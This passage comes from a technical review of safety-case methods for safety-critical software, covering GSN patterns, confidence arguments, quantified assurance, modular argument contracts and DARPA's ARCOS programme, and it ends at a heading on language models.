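| The developer has assessed and mitigated hazardous failures | Failure analysis covering skids and sensor faults, with a response to each | Failure analysis covering capture, lost contact and a signal that comes and goes | The main risks, but no analysis showing that the mitigations are adequate |

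An intermittent GPS signal shows why one row of evidence cannot replace another. If any return of GPS, however brief or inaccurate, restarts the 30-second count, the software could pass both timed tests and still let the vehicle drive for several minutes on poor position data. Engineers would have to think of that failure before they could design a test for it.

### An avionics system with a safety monitor

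The second case study by Hawkins and colleagues concerns an aircraft avionics unit that they do not identify. Hardware interlocks, independent of the software, partly protected against the unit's hazards. The designers had also divided the application software into a Controller and a Safety Monitor. The Controller carried out all the unit's functions, but it had to send every critical output to the Safety Monitor as a request. The Safety Monitor received the same inputs, continuously checked whether the system was in a safe state, and blocked any output that would break a defined safety property.

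These safety properties came from the hazard analysis. The developers wrote them in Z, a mathematical language for specifications, to make them precise. The project was at a fairly early stage, so the argument relied partly on plans for later work. Using the patterns, the team examined how the evidence at each tier would support the safety properties:

- For the software as a whole, system tests would compare its behaviour directly with the properties.
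- For the architecture, module tests would compare the Safety Monitor with its own Z specification. They would support the properties only if that specification captured them correctly.
- For the classes within the Safety Monitor, unit tests would compare the code with the design specification. The team found no evidence that the class design captured the properties.
- For the source code, static analysis would check the program against mathematical annotations in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language suited to proof. Someone would still have to show that the annotations captured the properties completely and correctly.

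The problem at the class level was an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that weakens confidence in a claim whether or not the software has a fault. Suppose one safety property is that the unit must not unlock a door while the cabin is pressurised, and the class design relies on a stored pressure reading that updates every ten seconds. A unit test could confirm that the Safety Monitor does not unlock the door when the stored reading is high. But if the pressure had risen since the last update, the Safety Monitor could still unlock the door, violating the safety property even though the class followed its design.

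The team concluded that the best remedy was to interpret the safety properties explicitly at every tier, so that tests and proofs at each level could check them. They also found that the developers had looked for new hazardous failures only in the architecture, and in a fairly unstructured way. The patterns require a similar analysis at the other tiers, since each new level of detail can introduce dangerous behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues believe that without the patterns the developers might well have found these gaps later, when fixing them would have cost more. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison project to confirm it.

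### How well the case studies test the patterns

Hawkins and colleagues wanted the patterns to meet four criteria:

- Software development teams should find them easy to understand and apply.
- They should be flexible enough for any safety-critical software.
- The resulting argument should focus on controlling the software's contribution to hazards.
- A reader should find it easy to judge whether the argument is sufficient.

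They concluded that the case studies gave them confidence on all four. The evidence is strongest for the focus on hazards. The Wildcat team had overlooked the software contribution until the pattern required them to consider it. The avionics developers commented that much of their focus was on general assurance work that did not address any specific contribution to a hazard. A developer could use that finding to direct effort towards the activities that matter most for safety.

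The evidence that the patterns are flexible is reasonable but limited. A driverless vehicle and an avionics unit are very different products, and the Wildcat was novel. But both projects were at an early stage, and two systems are too few to show that the patterns meet the criterion of suiting any safety-critical software.

The researchers who worked on the Wildcat had never used the patterns and had limited experience of safety cases, but they found the patterns relatively easy to apply. They were confused at first, though, because they had not separated the system's safety requirements from the software's contribution to the hazard. They would normally have taken this distinction from a fault tree, but prototypes often do not have one. Hawkins and colleagues advise teams without a fault tree to define the hazard and the software contribution explicitly, perhaps outside their main tables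 of requirements. They also acknowledge that the patterns need better instructions, especially for large and complex safety cases, and guidance on grouping arguments to match the software's design.

The Wildcat exercise was easier than a real safety case because it covered only one aspect of one hazard and ended before anyone had to find evidence and defend it. The newcomers were also researchers who wrote the paper with the catalogue's creators, so they could presumably ask for help more easily than an ordinary development team.

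The criterion about judging sufficiency has the least support. Hawkins and colleagues reasonably argue that explicit links between evidence and hazards make an argument easier to assess, but they do not report asking an independent assessor to review either argument, and neither case study includes a certifier's decision.

The evaluation was not independent either. Hawkins and Kelly created the patterns and were two of the paper's four authors, and the Ministry of Defence, which had commissioned the original guidance, funded the organisations that supported both studies. The paper does not report how long the work took or how many gaps the patterns revealed in total. In their catalogue, Hawkins and Kelly cite these case studies as showing that the patterns are effective. To test that, two similar teams could write arguments for the same system, one with the patterns and one without, and assessors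 who did not know which team had used them could look for gaps in both arguments.

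## Showing that the evidence supports the claim

Core GSN and the York software patterns leave the step from a claim to its evidence largely unexplained. Suppose the developers of a driverless vehicle claim that it avoids collisions with stationary objects on its routes, which cross wet and sloping ground. They cite a report of 500 test runs in which the vehicle always stopped or steered around the obstacle. A certifier has to ask whether those results are relevant to the claim and whether they can be trusted.

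### Relevance and trustworthiness

If all 500 runs took place on a dry, level track, the report could be accurate and trustworthy but not relevant enough, because it would show little about stopping on a wet slope. If the runs covered the real routes in all weathers but the bumper sensor that recorded collisions had a loose connection, the report would be relevant, but nobody could trust its collision data.

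*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) lists six ways in which software testing can fail to support a claim. It does not sort them, but most clearly affect one question more than the other.

| Problem | Question it affects | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The test cases do not fully capture the safety requirement | Relevance | All the obstacles were tall and solid, but the routes also have fallen branches |
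| The tests do not cover enough conditions | Relevance | No run took place on wet ground |
| The means of judging a pass or fail is faulty | Trustworthiness | The bumper sensor missed light contacts |
| The testers did not follow the procedure | Trustworthiness | They restarted runs that began badly and logged only the repeats |
| Someone corrupted the results before analysis | Trustworthiness | Some runs are missing from the log |
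| The testers used a different version of the system | Either | The report correctly names an old version (relevance), or wrongly names the new one (trustworthiness) |

Records of a good development process mainly help show that the evidence is trustworthy. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, argue that a rigorous process gives assurance about the quality of its outputs, such as test results and proofs, but does not show that those outputs demonstrate the safety function. An audit of the test team might have found the loose connection, but it would not have made results from a dry track any more relevant to a wet slope.

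Even a relevant and trustworthy report supports only a limited claim. If the 500 runs were independent and typical of real use, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is no higher than about one in 167 runs. According to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand per hour. The most critical aircraft software corresponds to a rate of one in a billion per flying hour, and they cite an estimate that testing to that level would take 114,155 years. Developers who claim a failure rate this low need other kinds of evidence, and an explanation of why that evidence is enough.

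### Stating what the evidence shows

One way to expose a gap is to write down exactly what an item of evidence shows before arguing from it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends this in its bottom-up method, which suits projects that already have analyses and test results but no argument. The author takes an item of evidence, asks what it demonstrates, and writes the answer as a low-level claim called an evidence assertion. The author then works upwards to broader claims, adds strategies and context, and checks back down that each claim has enough support. The last step is to join the result to a higher claim in the safety case. For the vehicle, the claims might run upwards like this:

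- In 500 runs on a dry, level track, software version 3 avoided every stationary obstacle.
- The vehicle avoids stationary obstacles on dry, level ground.
- The vehicle avoids stationary objects on its routes.

Nothing supports the last step for wet or sloping ground. An author who had drawn a single line from the top claim to the report could easily have missed this. The working group advises authors in this position to acknowledge the limits of the evidence and narrow the claim to fit, or to find a second item of evidence. Narrowing a claim can weaken the claims above it, so the author has to recheck those.

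The working group defines an evidence assertion as a statement about the evidence, whereas higher claims are about the system. One of its own examples blurs this distinction. For a fault tree, it gives the assertion that a hazardous failure occurs at a rate of one in 100,000 per hour, which is a statement about the system. The fault tree shows only that analysts calculated that rate, using a model and failure data that could be wrong. If the assertion were worded that way, reviewers could still question whether the calculated rate matches the actual one.

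### Confidence arguments and assurance claim points

The dry-track report leaves an assurance deficit, because nobody knows how the vehicle behaves on wet slopes. Hawkins and colleagues describe such gaps as blind spots, where the missing evidence might turn out to be good or bad. A list of deficits therefore gives reviewers places to look for evidence against the claim. Developers can reduce a deficit in four ways:

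- Change the design, for instance by making the vehicle slow down when its wheels slip.
- Restrict its use to dry ground.
- Add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as calculations of stopping distance on wet slopes.
- Strengthen the case for trusting the existing evidence, for instance by extending the tests to more conditions.

They accept that developers can rarely remove every deficit, and suggest that the effort spent on one should reflect the risk it poses.

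A confidence argument explains why a step or an item of evidence in the safety argument deserves trust. For evidence, Hawkins and colleagues offer a pattern with one branch for trustworthiness and another for appropriateness, or relevance. In each branch, the author has to show that there are good grounds for believing the evidence, that they have identified the deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. They can justify a remaining deficit by arguing that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety argument depends little on the point, or both. Trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and having two branches makes it harder for an author to leave out appropriateness.

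Filling in the pattern does not guarantee a strong argument. In one example, an insulin pump's design document might not describe the pump in use, because a patient could have modified it. The justification for accepting this deficit is that patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would very probably detect it. The lack of reports is weak evidence unless someone has looked for tampering, so the justification depends mostly on the pump's checks.

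In GSN, a small black square called an assurance claim point marks where a confidence argument applies. Hawkins and colleagues put these squares on the links between claims, and on the links from a claim or strategy to its context or evidence. Version 3 of the GSN standard also allows them on the context or evidence itself. On the vehicle's diagram, a square on the line between the claim and the test report would refer to an argument about wet ground, while a square on the report's circle would refer to an argument about the bumper sensor. The confidence argument can be a passage of text, a claim in the same diagram or a separate module.

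Hawkins and colleagues keep the safety argument separate from the confidence argument because mixing them had made safety arguments long and hard to follow. Writers were including anything that might bear on safety, sometimes "just in case", and the volume hid weak points and omissions. Under their rule, everything in the safety argument must have a direct role in controlling a hazard. The vehicle's braking distance belongs there, and the calibration of the test equipment belongs in the confidence argument. They report that early use produced clearer and smaller safety arguments, but they give no measurements.

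The separation adds work. A complete confidence argument would cover every inference, context and item of evidence, which Hawkins and colleagues concede may be impractical in a large safety case. They suggest prioritising the steps that matter most for reducing risk. Someone also has to check the separate confidence arguments for shared weaknesses. For instance, if the track tests and a computer simulation relied on the same faulty map, neither could make up for the other.

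*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) applies the same idea to systems in service. It proposes operational claim points, which connect the design-time argument to separate arguments about operation. If the vehicle's test results depended on good tyres, such a point could link to an argument that the operator inspects and replaces them.

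### From what was measured to what it means

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced a method that puts the explanation of the evidence into the main argument. The safety case author first makes a claim about something measured, which states what the evidence is, and then turns it into a claim about something useful, which states what the evidence means for the system. A sideclaim records the conditions under which this second step holds.

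*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from software testing. The measured claim is that the tests exercised the code to a specified level of coverage. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, which could be dangerous if a fault activated it. The sideclaim might require the testers to measure coverage on the code that the machine executes, which can differ from the source code.

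For the vehicle, the measured claim might be that it completed 500 runs without a collision, and the useful claim might be that it avoids stationary objects on its routes. The sideclaim would be that the test ground represents those routes, which is false for a dry track. The faulty sensor casts doubt on the measured claim instead. Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat a measured claim as certain once the evidence is available, though assessors can attach a probability to it or demand a supporting argument. That default is safe only if the author words the claim carefully, because the developers can be certain that the sensor recorded no collisions but not that none happened.

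Assessors must then decide how much the evidence weighs. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *CLARISSA*, which describes tools for Assurance 2.0, point out that being confident in a claim differs from being confident that the evidence justifies it. They use two measures, named after Keynes and Good, where C is the claim and E is the evidence:

- Keynes: log [P(C given E) / P(C)], or how much the evidence raises confidence in the claim.
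- Good: log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)], or how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

Suppose assessors are already 95 per cent sure that the vehicle can avoid obstacles on its routes. A vehicle that can do so would pass the dry-track tests 99 per cent of the time, but the track is so easy that an unfit vehicle would pass 90 per cent of the time. The ratio in Good's measure is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so a pass should raise the assessors' confidence only to 95.4 per cent. If a fit vehicle would pass tests on wet slopes just as often, but an unfit one only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio would be about 20, and a pass should raise their confidence from 95 to 99.7 per cent.

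Tests also provide weaker evidence when their results are less trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby model software tests that rely on an imperfect test oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is correct. In their model, correct software passes 98.5 per cent of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33.1 per cent of the time. If the developers first check that the specification is suitable for testing, which makes a sound oracle more likely, incorrect software passes 13.3 per cent of the time. The probability that software is correct after passing rises only from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent, but the ratio in Good's measure rises from about 3 to 7.5. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they made up the inputs and value the model more for the relationships it reveals than for its numbers.

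### Putting numbers on confidence

Researchers have tried since the 1990s to calculate how much confidence an entire argument justifies. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, reviews twelve proposals. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which calculate how the probability of one statement depends on the probabilities of others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. The twelfth takes weighted averages of scores.

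Numbers can make a judgement more precise. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals.

Graydon and Holloway objected that there was little evidence that any of the methods worked. Proposers usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer, and only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway then changed the inputs, where possible in the proposers' own examples, to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve proposals.

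One example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated two hazards. Using a method by Zhao and colleagues, 85 per cent confidence that the hazard list was complete gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01 per cent, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. An assessor could therefore get a reassuring result despite being almost certain that the developers had missed a hazard.

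Another counterexample applies to methods that average the confidence in separate claims. If one claim has 95 per cent confidence and another has 50, the average is 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 applies numbers only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound and resolved the doubts they found. Assessors would have rejected a hazard list that was almost certainly incomplete. If they had accepted it, confidence in safety would have dropped to 0.009 per cent, because the method multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the second counterexample contrived, because ten smaller test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than the original one.

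In Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, the assessor must also decide how the smaller claims relate to one another before choosing a calculation. They compare the results for three claims with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence. "Doubt" means 100 per cent minus confidence.

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
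| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third claims given the earlier ones | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| They address the same concerns in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The assessor's view of how the claims relate can therefore change the answer from 55 to 99.7 per cent. For example, track tests and a simulation might look independent, but they aren't if engineers built the simulation from the track data.

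The replies deal well with the hazard list but leave other problems. If assessors accepted nineteen claims at 95 per cent and one at 70, an equal-weight average would still be about 94 per cent, so they would have to inspect the individual figures to notice the weak claim. The new method can also produce odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and static analysis gives 90, for a combined 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by 90 per cent confidence that the two are independent, which leaves just under 90 per cent, less than testing gave alone. The result is cautious, but extra favourable evidence should not reduce confidence, and a developer using the numbers to compare two arguments might drop the static analysis.

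The recommended calculations have also changed quickly. In 2023, Varadarajan and colleagues favoured adding the doubts, which gives zero confidence in a claim that rests on twenty others at 95 per cent each. By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending this rule for general use because it made confidence in the top claim very low, whatever the argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied the earlier rules to a claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. With 48 per cent confidence in detecting the problem, 81 per cent in revising the safety case and 56 per cent in removing the function, adding the doubts gave zero and multiplying the confidences gave about 22 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby now consider multiplication exactly right for that argument, because each stage depends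 on the one before. Barrett and colleagues also found it difficult to obtain robust figures for the lowest claims, a problem that no formula for combining the figures can correct.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) still lists the measurement of confidence among the limitations of Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that surveys and interviews have found little enthusiasm for numerical methods among practitioners. In a March 2026 revision of their paper, they recommend the calculations as an additional tool for weighing cost against confidence at different levels of risk, and keep logical soundness and the search for objections as the main tests of an argument. This role is more modest than the one Graydon and Holloway warned against, helping to decide whether a critical system should enter service. For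 that purpose, Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. Bloomfield and Rushby instead defend the calculations with reasoning and worked examples.

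## Argument fragments and how they are joined

Manufacturers often put the same component into several systems, and any safety case for those systems needs an argument about that component. The component's developer can write this argument once as an argument fragment, keep it with its evidence and give it to whoever builds the next system. The potential saving is large, as Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues cite an estimate in *Generation of Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Safety Contracts* that certification accounts for 25 to 75 per cent of development costs.

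A fragment concerns a real component or body of evidence, whereas a pattern is abstract. A pattern might contain the claim that {Component X} responds in time, with a note on the kind of test that could support it, and its user has to fill the gaps sensibly. A fragment would name the component and its version, state the response time and cite the test report. Anyone reusing the fragment has to check that its claims still hold in the new system. One way to produce a fragment is to fill in a pattern for one component and attach the evidence.

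Other engineers can use a fragment safely only if it contains:

- A top claim that a larger argument might need, such as "the unit reports the vehicle's position to within 0.5 metres".
- The evidence, with the reasoning that links it to the claim.
- The context, including the component's version and the conditions in which the claim holds.
- The author's assumptions about the rest of the system.
- Any open claims, which the author cannot support and leaves to others.

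A fragment's top claim need not mention safety. Šljivo and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the fuel level in Scania trucks. If the estimate is too high, a truck could run out of fuel on a motorway without warning. The program's developer can argue that the estimates are accurate to within a certain margin, but only the truck's maker can argue that this margin is safe.

### Modules, away goals and contracts

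GSN has a modular extension for splitting an argument into separately kept parts, called modules, and joining them again. A module's author marks some claims, evidence and context as public, so other authors may refer to them. These public elements and any claims that still need support make up the module's interface.

A supplier can publish a module's interface and keep the rest of its argument private, perhaps to protect commercial secrets. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group makes the module's author responsible for ensuring that the interface matches the contents. A certifier who sees only the interface cannot check this, so has good reason to ask for the whole module.

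An author who needs support from another module can draw the link in several ways:

| Device | What it refers to | What happens if the support changes |
|---|---|---|
| Away goal | One public claim in a named module | The author may have to edit the link |
| Module reference | The whole argument in a named module | The author has to edit the link to use a different module |
| Contract reference | A separate record of which claims support which | The author edits the contract and leaves the original argument alone |

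The author can also mark a claim as "to be supported by contract" without naming the contract. This suits, for instance, a developer who does not yet know which computer a program will run on.

Kelly originally proposed recording contracts in tables. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of British aerospace companies, tried this on a military aircraft project. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the team struggled to fit the necessary information into the tables. The tables had no place to explain why a claim in one module supported a claim in another, and readers of the diagrams could not see the links.

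The group proposed writing each contract as a small goal structure instead. In its example, the argument for application software relies on the claim that the computer prevents undesired communication between programs. The computer's module has a public claim about partitioning, which keeps programs apart. The contract places one claim above the other and adds a strategy and a justification, so a reviewer can examine the rationale for the join. Version 3 of the GSN standard includes contracts of this kind and recommends them where the two claims do not correspond exactly, but still allows tables for simpler joins.

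### Joining a navigation unit to a truck

Suppose a port buys a driverless truck to move containers day and night. The truck's maker buys a navigation unit from a supplier, who provides a fragment arguing that the unit is accurate. The unit's camera recognises roadside marker posts, and the unit uses wheel-speed readings to estimate its position between them.

| | What the truck's argument needs | What the navigation fragment offers |
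|---|---|---|
| Claim | The truck knows its position to within 1 metre whenever it moves | The unit reports its position to within 0.5 metres |
| Speed | Up to 25 km/h | Up to 30 km/h |
| Surroundings | Port roads with marker posts | Roads with marker posts |
| Light | Day and night | Daylight only, in every test |
| Open claim | None | The truck supplies at least ten wheel-speed readings a second |

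The GSN standard has four checks for a join like this:

- Match the claims. An error below 0.5 metres is also below 1 metre, so the unit is more accurate than the truck requires.
- Compare the contexts and assumptions. The speeds and surroundings are compatible, but the light is not.
- Confirm that every element cited from another module exists there. If the navigation fragment cites a claim about wheel-speed readings in the truck's braking module, the author looks for it in that module's interface.
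- Decide whether the supporting claims are sufficient. They cover only part of the day, so they are not.

The join therefore fails, even though every statement in the fragment may be true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives a similar example, in which one module needs a property to hold seven days a week but another supports it only from Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid however good the weekday evidence is.

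Nobody has tested the navigation unit at night, so the truck's argument has an assurance deficit. The unit may still work at night, and reflective posts might even be easier to see in headlights. The port could restrict the truck to daylight, or the supplier could run tests at night. The maker could also add a laser-based unit for night work and support the claim with two fragments. The maker would then need to define "daylight" precisely, perhaps as a light level, because otherwise neither fragment might cover dusk.

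Whoever writes the contract could easily miss the problem. A GSN context applies only downwards, so if the supplier attached "all tests took place in daylight" to a claim near the bottom of the fragment, the public claim at the top would appear to have no such limit. Fenn and colleagues describe a similar problem in the avionics example, where the claim about partitioning seems general but a context lower down restricts it to two partitions. They advise including such restrictions in the contract. Under the GSN standard, authors should publish all context in scope for a public claim, including context inherited from above, but someone who applied this literally might leave out a limit from below. The supplier would do better to write the limit into the public claim: "in daylight, the unit reports its position to within 0.5 metres".

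Joining modules can also create a circular argument. The navigation unit is accurate only up to 30 km/h. If the truck's software uses the unit's reported position to look up the speed limit, the arguments for the position and the speed depend on each other. A mechanical speed limiter would break the loop. Two modules may support each other in separate branches of an argument, but someone has to trace the branches to check that they stay separate.

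Fenn and colleagues found it unrealistic to expect contexts from independently written modules to match word for word. A computer's argument might refer to operating modes that the application's author has never heard of, and the join could still be valid. The contract's author has to show that the supporting claim is good enough within the context of the claim above it, and that both sets of context can be true at once. This requires knowledge of the equipment. In the GSN standard's example of a subtle mismatch, the test computer's processor runs at a different speed from the one in the finished product. Fenn and colleagues left the general problem of context for further work.

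### A modular safety case for a mission computer

The Industrial Avionics Working Group gave these methods a serious test by applying them to a real aircraft, which Britain's Ministry of Defence was buying from BAE Systems. The ministry paid the group to write a modular safety case for the software in the mission computer. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) explains that another team wrote a conventional safety case in parallel so that the experiment would not put the programme at risk.

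In modular avionics, many programs share the same hardware, and engineers can change or move each program separately. Bate and Kelly argue that a conventional safety case cancels this benefit because it covers only one fixed configuration. For example, five programs with three versions each could be combined in 243 configurations. A modular approach might need only 15 arguments, one for each version of each program, although engineers would still have to check how the arguments join in each configuration they used.

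The group's main concern was the cost of changing a certified system. Its member companies had found that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of re-certification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The companies wanted re-certification cost to depend on the change instead.

The engineers began by predicting changes over the aircraft's life, such as new requirements from aircrew, different uses and obsolete hardware. They then chose module boundaries that would contain the most likely changes. For each software element, they recorded its guarantees and what those guarantees depended on. For instance, a moving map might guarantee to show the aircraft's position if it receives a new position every second and has enough memory. A navigation program might guarantee to supply those positions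 if its satellite receiver works. The engineers can link the map's need for positions to the navigation program's guarantee, but the argument for the map remains incomplete until someone has also shown that it has enough memory and that the receiver works.

When a program changes, engineers can follow these links to find the affected guarantees and reassess only those. This is safe only if the list of dependencies is complete. If nobody recorded that the map needs memory, a new program could use up the memory and nobody would know to reassess the map. The group identified dependencies by hand, which it considered adequate for the level of assurance this software required, and recommended a more formal method for systems with higher risks. When engineers choose module boundaries to suit predicted changes, an unexpected change could still affect many modules at once.

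The project led to several practical conclusions:

- Away goals spread the effects of change, because editing one module can force an edit in every module that refers to it. Contracts limit this.
- A large number of modules can hide the main argument. The group dealt with this by placing modules inside other modules and restricting which ones could refer to each other.
- The method suits large systems with modular designs, cooperative suppliers and plenty of expected changes. A small system may never repay the extra work at the start.
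- Engineers should plan the modules early. The group had to work from an existing design, which left less scope to adapt the design and the argument to each other.

Fenn and colleagues concluded that modular certification was feasible for this type of computer, but they did not show that it made re-certification cheaper. They expected a saving but gave no costs for either safety case, and the method for reassessing only the affected parts was still under development. Making the same change in both safety cases and comparing the work would have been a good test.

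Document control could also reduce the savings. If every module cites a specific version of the modules that support it, updating one module forces an update to the modules that cite it, and modules that support each other could need repeated revisions. The GSN standard suggests keeping the version numbers in one overall index.

### Fragments from safety contracts

Šljivo and colleagues try to reduce the work of writing fragments by generating them from safety contracts. Unlike a GSN contract, which records a join between modules, a safety contract describes the behaviour of one component. It pairs assumptions about the component's surroundings with guarantees that hold if those assumptions are true.

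The assumptions in a strong contract, such as a minimum amount of memory, must hold wherever anyone uses the component. The assumptions in a weak contract need to hold only where a system relies on the corresponding guarantee, such as a certain accuracy with one size of fuel tank.

Safety contracts should describe what the component does, not what one customer requires. In the Scania example, the fuel estimator must send a valid reading within two seconds of start-up. Šljivo and colleagues advise recording in the contract how long the estimator actually takes. If that were 1.4 seconds, an engineer could see that the component suited this truck but not another that required a reading within one second.

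Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016), in *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, derive the contracts from an analysis of failures. Engineers study each part on its own and write rules for how failures at its inputs affect its outputs. Software then combines the rules to work out the behaviour of the whole. Their simplified sensor estimator has a converter followed by a filter:

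| Failure at an input | Converter | Filter | Estimator as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value is missing | Passes on the failure | Passes on the failure | No estimate |
| A value is clearly wrong | Passes on the failure | Corrects it | No failure |

These results lead to a strong contract and a weak one. In the strong contract, if the inputs fail only by being missing or clearly wrong, the estimate may be missing but will not be clearly wrong. In the weak contract, if neither input is missing, the estimate will not be missing. The strong contract's assumption matters because the analysis did not consider other failures, such as late values or wrong but plausible ones. If those could occur in the new system, engineers would have to extend the analysis before using its results.

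For each contract that the new system satisfies, the generator writes a claim that the guarantee holds and supports it with two others, one that other components meet the assumptions and one about the evidence. It omits contracts that the system does not satisfy, along with their evidence, so the same component can yield different fragments for different systems. The generator organises the claims according to an existing pattern for showing that a type of failure is absent. It leaves open the pattern's branch about failures in whatever controls the component, such as the scheduler that decides when it runs.

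Šljivo and colleagues tried the method on a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a lifting arm. A faulty angle reading could make the arm move unintentionally and injure people nearby. The team reused a component that positions the arm automatically, which its developers had analysed without reference to this vehicle. According to its weak contracts, the component avoids sending wrong movement commands only if its angle readings and stored target position are correct. The loader's designers therefore had to show how the vehicle protected those inputs. They had fitted two angle sensors and a program to compare their readings, and protected the stored position with an error-detecting code.

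The component's analysis did not cover every failure at every input. For instance, it covered a missing or unintended activation request, but not one with a wrong value. The team could still use the analysis because the loader satisfied the strong contract, which excluded the failures it had not covered. This is useful because component developers cannot foresee every system. The team worked from an abstract model of the loader without access to its real software, so the study shows that the method can work on a realistic design, but not that the resulting argument was correct.

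Šljivo and colleagues warn that reusing evidence where it does not apply could create false confidence and make a system unsafe. Contracts derived from a failure analysis may be incomplete, and a generator can check only written assumptions. If the supplier of the port truck's navigation unit never recorded that its tests took place in daylight, the generator would still produce an apparently sound fragment for a truck that works at night.

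### ARCOS and the cost of evaluating components again

The US Defense Department faces the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2019 its research agency, DARPA, announced the Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme. DARPA (2019) explained that approval on one platform did not carry over to others, so certifiers had to evaluate each component again before it could go into a new system. GE Research (2022), a contractor on the programme, said that re-certifying modest code changes could take up to a year and cost up to $5 million.

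DARPA's programme description, *ARCOS*, identifies two problems with current practice. The volume of evidence can overwhelm human evaluators, who also interpret vague requirements differently, and there is no trustworthy way to combine separate component evaluations into an evaluation of the whole system. DARPA wanted certifiers to evaluate a component once and use the result as evidence in every system that contained it. It funded tools to generate and organise evidence and to build and assess assurance cases.

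GE Aerospace and the software company Galois built the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) to organise the evidence. Vanderbilt ISIS's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal* describes how RACK collects data from requirements tools, code repositories, design models and build systems and links them in a single database. Engineers can check whether the data follow set rules and search across components, for example for safety requirements without a passing test. This could help them assemble a fragment or find the evidence that a code change affects.

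The CLARISSA project built tools for Assurance 2.0, including reusable pieces of argument called theories. A theory resembles a pattern but includes its own justification. It sets out the conditions for using the argument, the evidence the user must supply and the likely objections. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that authorities could approve well-established theories in advance. Assessors of a particular system would then check whether its developers had applied the theory properly, without reconsidering the theory itself.

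One of their theories concerns static analysis, which examines code without running it. In simplified form, its top claim is that {Tool T} guarantees that {Code C} has {Property P} in {Environment E}. Developers fill in the terms in braces and attach the required evidence to produce a fragment about one program.

Varadarajan and colleagues demonstrated the tools on part of ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software, by arguing that it was fit to fly surveillance missions within a fixed boundary. They used four theories in a case with three main branches: that the requirements captured the intended behaviour, that the software implemented them correctly, and that it had no unacceptable effects. They also recorded possible defeaters, most of which concerned inadequate justifications or missing evidence. The demonstration shows that engineers can build much of a case from theories, but it does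 not include a certifier's decision or any figures for time or cost.

CLARISSA also has a standard format for claims, with separate entries for the object, its property and its environment. If the port truck's safety case used this format, "daylight" would appear in one entry and "day and night" in another, and a tool could compare the two. The tools can already check whether users have filled in a theory with the right kinds of detail. In 2023, however, the team was still exploring how to check that several theories were compatible when joined. This is close to the context problem that the avionics group had left open.

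Lockheed Martin is applying related ideas in production. Castillo-Effen (2022), in *Automated Evidence Generation for Continuous Certification*, proposed "evidential assurance case fragments", which package evidence with an explanation of what it shows. Software would generate the evidence, people would construct and assess the assurance cases, and both could reuse the fragments. Traub, in *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production*, describes ArcCert, a tool suite that Lockheed Martin began introducing under DARPA's auspices. It collects evidence and builds digital assurance cases during software development, so certifiers can follow progress from the start. Pilot projects have used it for DO-178, the aircraft software standard, and for a US military handbook on airworthiness. Users report that preparing for certification takes less time and effort, but Traub gives no figures.

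In June 2024, C4ISRNET's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* quoted a DARPA official who considered automatic checking viable but said the ARCOS programme was still developing it. ARCOS appears to have ended by 2026, since Vanderbilt ISIS's undated announcement, *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, refers to it in the past tense and offers its tools, data and lessons to the public. In these accounts, neither DARPA nor the contractors report measured savings or a case in which certifiers accepted an earlier evaluation of a component as evidence for a new system.

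## Filling in patterns with tools and language models

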